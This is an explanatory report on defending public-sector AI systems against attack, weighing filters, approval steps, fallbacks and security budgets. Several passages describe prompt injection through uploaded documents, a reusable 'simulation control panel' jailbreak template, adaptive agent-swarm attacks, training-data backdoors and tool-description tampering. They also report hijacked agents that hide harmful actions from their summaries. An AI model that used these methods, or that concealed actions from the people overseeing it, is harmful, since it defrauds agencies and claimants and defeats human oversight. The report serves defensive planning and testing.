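An output filter checks what the model produces before it reaches a user or another system. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks that tried to make models reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that did not fail was a filter in ordinary software, which let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

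Such a filter is easier to design because its designers know which secrets it has to stop. A benefits agency could similarly block any answer that contains a bank account number other than the claimant's own. It would have to test the filter on variations, such as a number written out in words. The agency could not write a comparable rule for a slanted summary or an undeservedly low fraud score, because neither can be detected from the output alone.

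### Checks on the origin of data and models

Public bodies can check where a model or dataset came from and whether anyone has changed it since. One method is to compute a short code, called a fingerprint, from a file. Any change to the file produces a different fingerprint, so a public body can compare the fingerprint of its copy of a model with the one the supplier published. This takes very little effort and detects tampering on the way from the supplier, but it can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the model when the supplier computed the fingerprint.

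Finding a backdoor of that kind is much harder. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes two approaches, both of which it considers significantly underdeveloped. Data auditing filters out suspicious training examples and records the source of the rest. Model auditing tests the finished model's behaviour and searches its parameters for malicious patterns. The paper also cites research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 later trained on, which let users bypass its safety rules.

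A public body that rents a model should concentrate on the data it controls. A benefits agency can record who changes the outcome of each fraud check, have a second employee confirm a sample, and compare each retrained model with the previous one on the same set of old claims. It also has to decide how often to retrain. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a report for the US Air Force, points out that retraining on data from real use keeps a model up to date but gives adversaries a chance to influence it.

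*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five partner agencies, recommends a list of approved tools and versions for agents. If an agent can use only the version that staff checked, an outsider can't rewrite a tool's description without staff noticing, as Invariant Labs did in its WhatsApp demonstration. The drawback is that someone has to review every update, including urgent security patches.

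### Second models and independent sensors

A second model can check the first one's decisions, so that an attacker has to fool both. The benefit depends on whether the same attack works on both models:

chance of fooling both = chance of fooling the first × chance that the same attack also fools the second

If an attacker fools each of two models 5% of the time and the failures are unrelated, both fail 0.25% of the time. If 60% of the attacks that fool the first model also fool the second, both fail 3% of the time, which is 12 times as often.

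Evidence from a large public competition suggests that the same attacks often work on different models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then tried a selection of the successful attacks on the other models. Those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the others between 44% and 81% of the time, while those that had beaten the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. Adding a cheap second model to guard a good one is therefore poor protection.

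The second model is more useful if it receives different information from the first. If it receives the proposed payment and the claimant's record, but never the uploaded letter, it can't follow instructions hidden in the letter. A defence ministry can do the same by adding radar to its cameras. RAND recommended combining sensors, but didn't test whether this stops an attacker. In either case, somebody has to decide what happens when the two models or sensors give conflicting results, which usually means more work for staff.

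### Human approval of risky actions

A person who approves an agent's actions can stop a harmful one if they know what they are approving. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and gave no sign of it in its final message. In one scenario, the attacker had to make an agent that was checking for urgent emails mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Participants succeeded 8,648 times in all. An agent's log would often show the harmful action, but Dziemian and colleagues consider such logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

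An approver should therefore get the facts from a source other than the agent. For a refund, the payment system can display the amount and the recipient's account next to the original claim, without the agent's explanation. A forged claim may still deceive the approver, but that risk existed before the organisation used an agent.

Having staff approve an AI system's actions takes a lot of their time. If an agency sends 200 payments a day to staff for approval and each takes three minutes to check properly, the checks take ten hours a day. There is also little evidence on how well people make these checks under attack. In 2023 the National Academies found that the effect of attacks on people and AI working together was not well understood.

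### A fallback that works without the AI

If staff suspect an attack, they need to be able to switch the model off and keep the service running. Software can also do this. The National Academies describe a monitor that compares an AI system's output with preset limits and takes control when the system goes outside them. For example, a benefits agency whose fraud model normally flags 8% of claims could return to random selection and simple rules if the share suddenly fell to 3%. Such a monitor would detect a poisoned model that had become useless, but it would miss an attack that got 20 false claims through among 10,000, because the share of claims flagged would barely change.

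The main burden of a fallback is maintaining the skills it needs, so staff need to practise the manual process. If an agency has replaced most of its claims staff with a model, the remaining few can't process every claim by hand, so managers have to decide in advance which cases come first.

A skilled attacker may try to trigger the fallback. Someone who knows that the agency uses simpler checks when its model is off could cause a false alarm and submit claims during the outage. The agency can reduce this risk by holding large payments until the model is back.

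### How much does an attacker's skill matter?

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest recent measurement. Researchers at Google DeepMind built 100 scenarios in which an agent carries out a user's request and a tool returns text the attacker controls. The attacker was a swarm of 16 AI agents in eight teams, which shared notes, copied each other's best attempts and had up to 320 tries per scenario. The researchers changed the model behind the swarm but kept the method the same.

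| Model under attack | Scenarios it resisted: weaker attacker (Gemini 3.8 Flash), 150 tries | Stronger attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 tries | Stronger attacker, up to 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

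Gemini 4 Argon looked invulnerable until it faced an equally capable attacker. The last three models, all open-weight, resisted almost no attacks, which matters to public bodies that run such models on their own computers.

The test favoured the attacker in some ways. The researchers switched off the extra defences that Google runs around its models, and the swarm had access to its target's responses. The attacks also requested harmless actions, such as logging somebody's blood pressure during a request to book a tutor. A model might refuse an instruction it detected as harmful, so real thefts could be harder.

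These results and the earlier ones suggest that the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is roughly the gap between an adversary who copies attacks and one who can develop them. A current model with a filter may be enough against an adversary who copies attacks. Against one who can develop them, the evidence favours measures that work even if the attacker fools the model, such as limits for each task and output rules in ordinary software.

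An unskilled attacker can close that gap with somebody else's help. In the competition, one participant wrote a template that told the model it was inside a simulation with a control panel. With small changes, the template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and anybody who obtained it could have used it. AI can also supply the skill. The attacker in *AutoDojo* was a commercial model that anyone could rent, and it needed only six rounds.

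Claimants find it harder to get feedback when an agency takes weeks to reply. But if the agency uses a standard commercial assistant with default settings, they can buy the same assistant and practise on it.

### How to red-team an AI-enabled system

The National Academies' report and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) concern military systems, but their advice on testing also suits a civilian body. A benefits agency could combine it with the lessons of the CAISI test as follows:

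1. **Involve the testers while the system is still on paper.** The guidebook asks for this so that developers write requirements that somebody can test. "The system resists prompt injection" is too vague. "No uploaded document can cause a payment to an account that is not on file" is something a red team can try to disprove.
2. **Give the team two starting points.** The National Academies distinguish an adversary who stays outside and manipulates what the AI sees from one who first breaks into the network. At the agency, one group of testers would have only a claimant's account, and another would start with a stolen staff password.
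3. **Let the attackers adapt.** They should know which defences the agency uses and be able to try again after a failure.
4. **Score each harm separately.** In CAISI's test, the average of 57% concealed large differences. The agent often ran a malicious program, which could be very damaging, but rarely completed a mass theft of files.
5. **Sabotage the model on purpose.** The National Academies suggest simulating a backdoor attack to find out whether the monitor notices.
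6. **Include the staff.** Some of the approvers should receive requests from a hijacked agent without knowing that a test is under way.

The agency should reserve part of its budget for fixing ordinary security weaknesses. The National Academies judged that attacks requiring unrestricted access to a model are unlikely to be practical against well-protected systems, and that break-ins through ordinary weaknesses may be the larger risk. They add that an attacker can sometimes develop an attack on a more accessible model and then use it on the real target.

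Few organisations have tested AI this way under realistic conditions. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military researchers eye project to assess vulnerabilities of artificial intelligence* reports on the first notice of SABER, a project of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA knew of no organisation that assessed the vulnerability of military AI already in use, and concluded that its battlefield risks were unknown. It proposed a permanent team that would attack ground and air vehicles due to enter service within one to three years. The team would combine physical tricks, AI-specific attacks, hacking and electronic warfare, much as a real enemy would.

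### Why a passed test is weak evidence

Red teaming can prove that a system can be broken, but not that it is secure, because a failed attempt shows only that a particular team did not find a way in the time it had.

Testing has limits for conventional software too, but AI makes them worse. The Department of Defense says comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, because their outputs are unpredictable and can change when the input changes slightly. Developers also change these systems often, so a test result may describe a version that is no longer in use.

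Backdoors are an extreme case. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000. The number of possible triggers is

10,000³ = 1,000,000,000,000

and a team that tried 1,000 of them every second would need almost 32 years. The National Academies call testing against all possible triggers intractable, and recommend making such attacks hard to carry out and monitoring the system while it runs.

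Tests also go out of date when attackers improve. By autumn 2026, attacks saved from the public competition succeeded against recent Gemini models less than 1% of the time. Kurakin and colleagues then found successful attacks on Gemini 4 Argon in 34 of their 100 scenarios. A buyer who relied on the saved attacks could have wrongly concluded that prompt injection was nearly solved.

Test results are more reliable for comparing products. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that the models differed sharply in security and that the more capable ones were not always more secure. A public body choosing between two suppliers can reasonably prefer the one whose model held up better against the same attackers, as long as it still plans for that model to fail.

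### The May 2026 guidance on agents

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on AI agents from six cyber security agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guidance includes the Australian Signals Directorate's recommendation to use approved lists of tools. Its central advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

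The agencies illustrate the danger with a hypothetical AI agent that handles purchasing. To save effort, an organisation gives the agent access to the finance system, email and contract files, and reviews those permissions only once. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's access, and changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted account made the changes and approvals.

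Much of the agencies' advice follows from cases like this. An organisation should start an agent on a small task and give it more freedom only after it has performed well. The agent must not be able to change its own permissions or write to its own logs. When it is uncertain, it should stop and ask a person. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human also approve those with high stakes.

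That last suggestion does not fit well with the advice to use agents only for low-risk work, but it makes sense as protection for organisations that go further than the agencies recommend, as some governments already have. Ukraine's Diia.AI issues official certificates, and there are plans for America.gov to handle applications.

The guidance lists well over a hundred practices without ranking them, so a small organisation can't tell which to adopt first. The 2026 tests help by giving good support to limits that software enforces outside the model, and much weaker support to filters for hidden instructions and checks by a second agent. The agencies recommend all of these, but say that input controls only partly reduce the risk and that no organisation should rely on a single mechanism.

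### When to leave AI out

Sometimes no additional measures can make a system both safe and useful. The agencies suggest first asking whether an agent is the right tool. An organisation may be able to drop a low-value process, and many repetitive tasks need only ordinary software. If a council wants to send a reminder 30 days before a parking permit expires, a simple program can do it, and instructions in a letter to the council can't change what the program does.

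For tasks that do seem to need AI, a public body has good reason to say no when all of the following are true:

- An adversary would gain a lot from a wrong result.
- The system has to read material that the adversary can write.
- Staff could not reverse the result, or would not notice it in time.
- No check outside the model can tell a right result from a wrong one.

An agent that reads asylum applications and decides them without review would meet all four conditions. So would one that reads emails from strangers and can forward a ministry's secret files to outside addresses. GOV.UK Chat meets at most the second condition, since its users can type what they like but have little to gain and can do little damage.

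A protected agent may also complete too few tasks to be worth using. In the messaging test of Progent, the protected agent completed about a fifth of its tasks. If an agency got a similar result, staff would have to do the remaining tasks and check the agent's work, so they might be better off without it.

Leaving AI out also has drawbacks. People make mistakes, take bribes and believe forged letters too, and a backlog of claims harms those waiting for money. Employees without an approved tool may turn to an unapproved one. A refusal to use AI is easiest to justify when it covers only the dangerous part of a task. In the asylum example, a model could still translate documents and find missing pages while a caseworker reads the evidence and decides. An attacker could also target the translation, so the caseworker would need a human translator for disputed passages.

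## How should limited money and staff be divided?

Public bodies can rarely afford every defence that would help, and their security teams compete for money with the services they protect. Each body therefore has to decide what to buy first and what to leave out. NIST, the British government and RAND have each published a way to set priorities. NIST ranks security outcomes, the British government sorts systems by the adversaries they face, and RAND ranks defences by the threats they address. None of these methods compares the price of a measure with the losses it prevents, so public bodies also have to make that comparison themselves.

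### NIST's priorities for each outcome

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary list of 106 outcomes for a security programme, such as knowing which laws apply. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary draft for NIST, proposed three priorities for each outcome, one for each of these aims:

- **Secure:** protect the organisation's own AI systems, including the data and suppliers they depend on.
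- **Defend:** use AI to improve the organisation's defences, for example by sorting security alerts.
- **Thwart:** withstand AI-assisted attacks, whatever their target.

An organisation should normally start with outcomes marked 1 (high) and then turn to those marked 2 (moderate). A 3 means "foundational", which is less urgent but, as Megas and colleagues stress, not the same as unimportant. These rows come from the part of the draft on governance:

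| Outcome | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation understands its legal and contractual duties (GV.OC-03) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| It understands which of its services outsiders depend on (GV.OC-04) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| It understands which services it depends on itself (GV.OC-05) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| It has stated how much risk it will accept (GV.RM-02) | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The third row has a high priority under "Secure" because AI output is unpredictable. A benefits agency that relies on a fraud model needs to know what would stop working if the model failed. Attackers' use of AI doesn't change this need, so the priority under "Thwart" is only 3. In the last row, "Thwart" has the highest priority because attackers with AI can make an earlier decision about acceptable risk out of date.

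The draft is less helpful for dividing money between the two kinds of threat. "Secure" covers both AI-specific and conventional attacks on AI systems, without separating them. The draft assumes that an organisation already has a working security programme, which many public bodies lack. Because it ranks outcomes within each aim, a rank of 1 under "Secure" cannot be compared with a rank of 1 under "Thwart". A council whose only AI is a chatbot that answers questions about bin collections could give most of the "Secure" column little attention but would still face AI-assisted attacks on its payroll.

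Megas and colleagues call the choice of priorities subjective, and the next version may drop them. NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft and found that people did not understand how to use the priorities. Its *Discussion Essay* (2026), circulated before a meeting in April, offers four options: define the three levels better, add a fourth level for work that has to come first, replace the priorities with a rating of how much AI changes each outcome, or remove the priorities altogether, which NIST prefers.

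NIST argues that priorities differ too much between sectors, may conflict with those in its other profiles and would soon go out of date. It also worries that managers may struggle to get money for anything it gives the lowest priority. These are good reasons to leave priorities out of a document that hospitals, shops and power companies will all use. But a small public body without specialists would lose one of the few indications of where to start. The rating of how much AI changes each outcome might have been a better compromise, because an existing security team could use it to see where it needs new skills.

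NIST planned to publish the next draft in 2026. In August, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) still described comments from a January workshop as material for that draft. NIST could therefore still withdraw the 2025 priorities, so a public body that uses them should record its own reasons for each one.

### The two GovAssure profiles

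British government organisations check their critical systems through a scheme called GovAssure, which produced the reviews the National Audit Office reported on. Government Security Group's *Government Cyber Security Policy Handbook* describes the scheme's two standards, called profiles. The baseline profile is the minimum for every organisation and deals with attackers of average or lower capability, who mostly do not choose a particular target. The enhanced profile adds more advanced controls for systems that may attract persistent and capable attackers.

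Both profiles use the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework, which has 39 outcomes. A system can achieve an outcome, not achieve it or, in some cases, partly achieve it, and the profile sets the result that the system needs. Government Security Group's *Introduction to the Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF)* explains that officials do not expect organisations to achieve all 39, because doing so would probably be out of proportion to the risks and waste resources.

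Organisations choose a profile for each critical system. Reasons to choose the enhanced profile include that the system holds sets of personal data, is used for national security work or supports critical infrastructure. A benefits agency might use the enhanced profile for its payments database and the baseline profile for its public website, which would concentrate expensive controls where an adversary has most to gain.

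The government acknowledges that with the cheaper baseline profile, staff may detect an attack late, and may learn of a sophisticated one only when an outsider tells them. Even with the enhanced profile, it does not assume that a system can keep out an advanced state.

GovAssure sorts adversaries by capability and targeting, but not by whether they would attack the AI or something else. To write the profiles, officials modelled the most likely damaging attacks on government and worked out which practices would stop them. They used ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of hacking techniques used against computers and networks. MITRE lists attacks on AI in a separate catalogue, ATLAS, so AI-specific attacks probably had little influence on the profiles. The benefits agency could put its claims agent on the enhanced profile and make staff accounts much harder to steal without doing anything about hidden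 instructions in claimants' documents. It would have to consider AI-specific attacks separately.

### RAND's guide and tool

*AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) gives advice on every type of AI system. Its online tool recommends controls based on the user's answers, so a council and a defence ministry can get different advice.

To rank the controls, RAND started from published lists of threats to AI systems and to the software interfaces around them. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* says that the order depends on a weighted sum:

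score of a control = total weight of the threats it addresses

For AI that an organisation uses internally, RAND ranks regular monitoring of how people use the model first, followed by strict checks on inputs, firewalls and network separation, encryption, and regular security assessments. RAND matches encryption with five threats and monitoring with only three, so the weights evidently affect the order more than the number of threats does. RAND offers this order only as a starting point, and an organisation that faces different threats could reasonably arrive at a different one.

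The score depends on which threats a control addresses, not on how well it stops them. For AI in services that outsiders use, input checks come first, although Ma and colleagues found in 2026 that filters let through many attacks when the attacker could adapt. The score also leaves out price, so a cheap control that scores slightly lower may be the better purchase.

RAND's method has the advantage of putting conventional and AI-specific threats on the same scale. A firewall, for example, gets credit both for blocking unauthorised access and for reducing the risk of a tampered component. The design-phase controls in RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* are mostly conventional, such as access control, encryption and staff training. Some, such as guards and biometric locks, matter mainly to organisations that run models on their own premises.

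RAND's *The AI Threat Landscape* (2026) also rates attacks by difficulty and consequence. An attack has low difficulty if it takes minimal skill and uses readily available tools. It has high consequences if, for instance, it exposes personal data or causes the organisation to lose control of its operations. A public body that can't put numbers on its risks could use these ratings to prioritise defences against easy attacks with serious consequences.

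| | NIST's draft profile | GovAssure profiles | RAND's guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it sorts | Security outcomes | Critical systems | Controls for AI systems |
| Conventional attacks | Assumes that a programme exists; a separate column for AI-assisted attacks | The main concern | Included if they threaten an AI system |
| AI-specific attacks | Included under "Secure" | Probably little covered | Included, on the same scale |
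| Main weakness for budgeting | NIST may drop the priorities | Only two levels | Ignores cost and how well controls work |

RAND's guide covers only AI systems, so it cannot help a manager choose between protecting a chatbot and replacing an old licensing database. To choose, the manager needs to see both risks in one place. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft for NIST, recommends that organisations feed their registers of technology risks into a single risk profile for the whole organisation. If each entry includes a likelihood and a financial cost, managers can compare very different risks.

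### A benefits agency with €1.1 million

Suppose a benefits agency has €1.1 million to spend on security this year. A fraudster could manipulate its claims agent, an AI agent that reads documents and triggers payments, but nobody knows the probability, *p*, of this happening in a given year. The figures in this example are invented.

| Risk | Chance in a year | Cost if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional breach | 0.2 | €20 million |
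| Manipulation of the claims agent | *p* | €10 million |

| Measure | Price for a year | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the agent's powers | €0.1 million | Cuts the cost of manipulation from €10 million to €3 million |
| Conventional hardening | €1 million | Halves the chance of a breach and cuts *p* by 20% |
| AI-specific defence | €1 million | Cuts *p* by 70% |

Hardening reduces *p* a little because some fraudsters would reach the claims agent through a stolen staff account. The agency can afford the cap and one of the two larger measures, but not all three.

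The expected loss from a risk is its probability multiplied by its cost. It is an average over many years, and the loss in any particular year may be nothing or the full amount. In millions of euros, the agency's expected loss before it buys anything is

0.2 × 20 + *p* × 10 = 4 + 10*p*

Hardening prevents 0.1 × 20 = 2 of the conventional losses and 0.2 × 10*p* = 2*p* of the losses from manipulation. The AI-specific defence prevents 0.7 × 10*p* = 7*p*. Without the cap, the AI-specific defence is therefore better only if

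7*p* > 2 + 2*p*, which means *p* > 0.4

In other words, the agency would have to expect a successful manipulation more than twice every five years. With the cap, each manipulation costs only 3, and the condition becomes

2.1*p* > 2 + 0.6*p*, which means *p* > 1.33

A probability cannot exceed 1, so hardening is always the better purchase once the agency has capped its agent. If fraudsters could succeed several times a year at €3 million each, *p* would be an average number of incidents and could exceed 1.33. A cap on the agent's total payments for the year would prevent this.

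The table gives the expected yearly loss in millions of euros, excluding the cost of the measures, for every combination the agency can afford.

| Purchase | Price | *p* = 0.02 | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.4 | *p* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Cap | 0.1 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| AI-specific defence | 1.0 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| Hardening | 1.0 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
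| Cap and AI-specific defence | 1.1 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| **Cap and hardening** | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.9 |

The cap and the AI-specific defence each remove 70% of the expected loss from manipulation, but the cap costs a tenth as much. If the agency also buys hardening, the cap pays for itself once *p* exceeds about 0.018, or one manipulation in 56 years. The cost of the cap has to include the time staff spend on payments above the limit. If that raised the cost to €0.5 million, the cap would pay for itself only once *p* exceeded about 0.09, and the agency could no longer afford both the cap and hardening.

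The same calculation shows when the agency should ask for more money. After the cap and hardening, an AI-specific defence would save another 0.7 × 0.8*p* × 3 = 1.68*p* million euros, assuming the two reductions in *p* multiply. The defence would be worth €1 million only if *p* were above about 0.6.

### When AI-specific defence comes first

The result depends heavily on the cost of a manipulation. If both measures have the same price, the threshold is

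*p* = conventional losses that hardening prevents ÷ (cost of a manipulation × difference between the two cuts in *p*)

In the example the difference is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, which gives these thresholds:

| Cost of a manipulation | AI-specific defence is better if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|
| €3 million (capped) | 1.33, so never |
| €10 million | 0.4 |
| €40 million | 0.1 |
| €100 million | 0.04 |

A defence ministry's AI office assistant could belong in the bottom row. Analysts need it to search secret files, so removing that access would make it useless. If a spy used hidden instructions to make it copy a list of informants, a payment limit wouldn't reduce the damage. With the other figures unchanged, the AI-specific defence would be the better purchase if the ministry expected such an attack more than once in 25 years.

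The threshold also depends on the assumption that AI-specific defence cuts *p* by 70%. Ma and colleagues' results for adaptive attacks imply a cut of about 47% for PIGuard, a filter, and 88% for DRIFT, which restricts the agent's actions. Without the cap, these cuts would put the agency's threshold at about 0.75 for PIGuard and 0.3 for DRIFT. A buyer who relied on PIGuard's perfect score against fixed attacks would get a threshold of 0.25 and might choose the filter too readily.

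Even the figures for adaptive attacks flatter a defence if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose a fraudster sends ten documents, each with an independent 6.4% chance of success, the rate against DRIFT. The chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.064)¹⁰ ≈ 0.48

Without the defence, at least one of the ten attempts would almost certainly work. The defence cuts the fraudster's chance of success by 88% on a single attempt, but by only about 52% over all ten. The agency therefore needs to ask suppliers for results over many attempts, and to limit how often one claimant can try.

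### Attackers take the cheapest route

So far the example has treated the two risks as separate, but a fraudster who wants a false payment may be able to choose between them. Suppose getting the payment costs €20,000 using stolen passwords and €50,000 by attacking the AI. A rational fraudster would steal passwords, and would still do so if the agency made its AI three times as expensive to attack.

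| What the agency strengthens | Cost through passwords | Cost through the AI | Fraudster's cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €20,000 | €50,000 | Passwords, €20,000 |
| The AI only | €20,000 | €150,000 | Passwords, €20,000 |
| Passwords only | €80,000 | €50,000 | The AI, €50,000 |
| Both | €80,000 | €150,000 | Passwords, €80,000 |

Stronger passwords raise the fraudster's cost by €30,000, not €60,000, because attacking the AI then becomes the cheapest route. That would stop a fraud worth €40,000, but to stop one worth €70,000 the agency would have to strengthen both the passwords and the AI. A fraud worth €100,000 would be profitable even then. In that case it may be better to reduce the fraud's value with a limit in the payment system, which works whichever route the fraudster takes.

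Hardening might therefore raise *p* in the worked example instead of cutting it by 20%. Suppose hardening drives so many fraudsters to the AI that *p* doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. Without the cap, the agency's expected loss would be €6 million with hardening and €4.6 million with AI-specific defence, so choosing hardening would be a mistake. With the cap, hardening would still be better, with an expected loss of €3.2 million against about €4.2 million. The cap therefore also protects the agency if it misjudges how fraudsters will react.

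Attackers can switch only between routes that lead to what they want. A ransomware gang that wants to encrypt files gains nothing by manipulating an AI claims agent, and a prankster who wants an embarrassing chatbot screenshot can't get one by stealing payroll records. Costs also differ between attackers. A clerk who already has a login doesn't need to buy a password, while someone who buys a ready-made injection tool might be able to attack the AI for less than €20,000.

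The agency will not know exactly how much effort each attack route takes, but it mainly needs to rank the routes. A red team can record how long each one takes. If the team needs three days to trigger a false payment with a stolen password and ten days with uploaded documents, the agency should deal with passwords first and then repeat the test. It should also repeat the test when somebody publishes a working attack on its AI, because that could suddenly reverse the order.

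### If nobody can know the likelihood

One objection is that the calculation depends on *p*, which nobody can measure. Published cases don't give a rate of attacks per AI system, and a capable adversary may change its plans at any time. A manager could choose almost any value of *p* to get the answer they wanted, and the result would look more precise than the evidence justifies.

This is a good argument against a single estimate, but the agency only has to judge whether *p* is above or below the threshold. Without the cap, that means judging whether fraudsters would successfully manipulate the claims agent more than twice in five years. The agency's fraud investigators may disagree about whether *p* is 0.01 or 0.2, but both are below the threshold of 0.4, so the choice is the same. With the cap, they can choose between the two larger measures without discussing *p*.

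The agency should test the other numbers in the same way, since they are uncertain too. If the chance of a conventional breach is 0.1, hardening prevents only €1 million of conventional losses, and the threshold falls to 0.2 without the cap and 0.67 with it. With the cap, AI-specific defence could now be the better choice in theory, but only if the agency expected two manipulations every three years, and it has no other reason to think its AI is attacked that often.

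The ministry's decision is harder because its threshold of 0.04 lies within any reasonable range for *p*. It can compare how badly each choice could turn out. The table gives expected yearly losses in millions of euros, assuming that a manipulation costs €100 million.

| *p* | With hardening | With AI-specific defence | Cost of choosing wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.04 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 0 |
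| 0.2 | 18.0 | 10.0 | 8.0 |

If the ministry buys AI-specific defence and *p* is 0.01, it loses €1.5 million a year compared with the better choice. If it buys hardening and *p* is 0.2, the corresponding loss is €8 million. AI-specific defence is therefore the choice that has tolerable results in every case, even if most of the ministry's experts think the lower value of *p* is more likely.

That conclusion depends on the highest plausible value of *p*. If it were 0.05, wrongly choosing hardening would cost only €0.5 million, and hardening would become the safer option. The safer option changes at about 0.07. Anyone selling AI-specific defence therefore has a reason to argue for a high upper figure. The ministry can protect itself by agreeing on the range, and recording the reasons for it, before anyone does the calculation.

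Sometimes it makes sense to pay for better evidence first. A study of *p* could be worthwhile for the ministry because it might move the range to one side of the threshold. For the benefits agency with a capped agent, no result would change the choice between hardening and AI-specific defence, so a study for that purpose would waste money. The agency may still want to search its claims for manipulation so that it can stop any it finds.

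### Hours as well as euros

Money does not help much if nobody is available to do the work. Suppose the agency's engineers have 1,200 hours left this year after routine work. The cap would take 150 hours and hardening would take 900. The AI-specific defence would take 1,300, because the engineers would have to adjust it to the agency's documents and test it again after every update. The agency could not install this defence this year even with a larger budget.

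If hours are scarcer than money, the agency should compare what each measure saves per hour. At a *p* of 0.2, and if the agency bought only one measure, the calculation would be:

| Measure | Expected saving | Hours | Saving per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | €1.4 million | 150 | about €9,300 |
| Hardening | €2.4 million | 900 | about €2,700 |
| AI-specific defence | €1.4 million | 1,300 | about €1,100 |

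Some measures also create work for other staff. If a filter flags 2% of 100,000 documents a year and each one takes an employee six minutes, claims staff will spend 200 hours a year on them. Those hours don't appear in the security budget, so the people who choose the filter can easily overlook them.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

Expected losses are a poor guide to rare disasters. A one-in-ten yearly chance of losing €20 million and a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of losing €2 billion both have an expected loss of €2 million a year. The agency could recover from the smaller loss, but the larger one might stop it paying benefits at all. The probability of a rare disaster is also hard to estimate from past experience. Researchers would need about 3,000 agency-years of reliable records without a single case to show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance was below one in a thousand.

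The threshold formula is also unreliable when the possible loss is very large. If a manipulation could cost €10 billion, AI-specific defence would be a better use of money than hardening at any *p* above 0.0004, or once in 2,500 years. Nobody can tell whether a real risk is above or below that. Someone can therefore use the formula to justify almost any defence by assuming a large enough loss, and someone else can use it to dismiss the same risk by choosing a slightly smaller *p*.

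For losses of this size, a public body should first decide which outcomes it must never allow, however unlikely, and then design the system so that they can't happen. For example, an agency might decide that no AI agent may change the bank details of more than 100 claimants in a day, and enforce this limit in ordinary software. RAND's *Considerations for High-Risk AI Systems* similarly calls for stronger safeguards where an AI system's use or abilities make it especially dangerous. The public body can then use the arithmetic to divide the rest of the budget.

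Some harms never appear in a public body's accounts. If a manipulated AI agent stops a family's benefits for a month, the agency may lose nothing, or even save money for a while, but the family may be unable to pay the rent. An agency that counts only its own losses will spend too little on protecting claimants. It can estimate some of the harm to them from compensation and the cost of emergency housing, but any price for a death or the exposure of an informant would be arbitrary.

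The calculation also adds the two risks as if they were unrelated. But one stolen administrator's password could let an attacker breach data and manipulate an AI agent in the same week, and responding to both would stretch the agency's staff. The average yearly loss might be the same, but the worst week would be much worse, so the agency needs a larger reserve than one based on the average.

Shared risks cause a similar problem on a larger scale. If 50 agencies rent the same AI agent, each may reasonably decide that its own expected loss is too small to justify a €1 million defence, even though a single flaw could affect all 50 on the same day. The government could pay for one thorough test of the product and divide the cost among the agencies. A €1 million test would cost each agency €20,000.

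## Who should be in charge, and how should attacks be detected and handled?

A public body needs someone to run its defences, watch for attacks and decide how to respond to suspected ones. Specialists disagree about whether the existing cyber security team should do this for AI-enabled systems or whether AI needs its own programme.

### One security team or two?

One reason to have a single team handle attacks on both AI and conventional systems is that many of the same methods work against both. Phishing, stolen passwords and unpatched software account for far more known incidents than attacks on models, and they also work against AI-enabled systems. Kate, technical director for security of AI research at the UK's NCSC, told Grant Powell of BCS, a British professional body for IT, that most recent "AI supply chain attacks" were really traditional software compromises. She said the NCSC builds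 on its long-standing cyber expertise and does not treat AI as an isolated technology.

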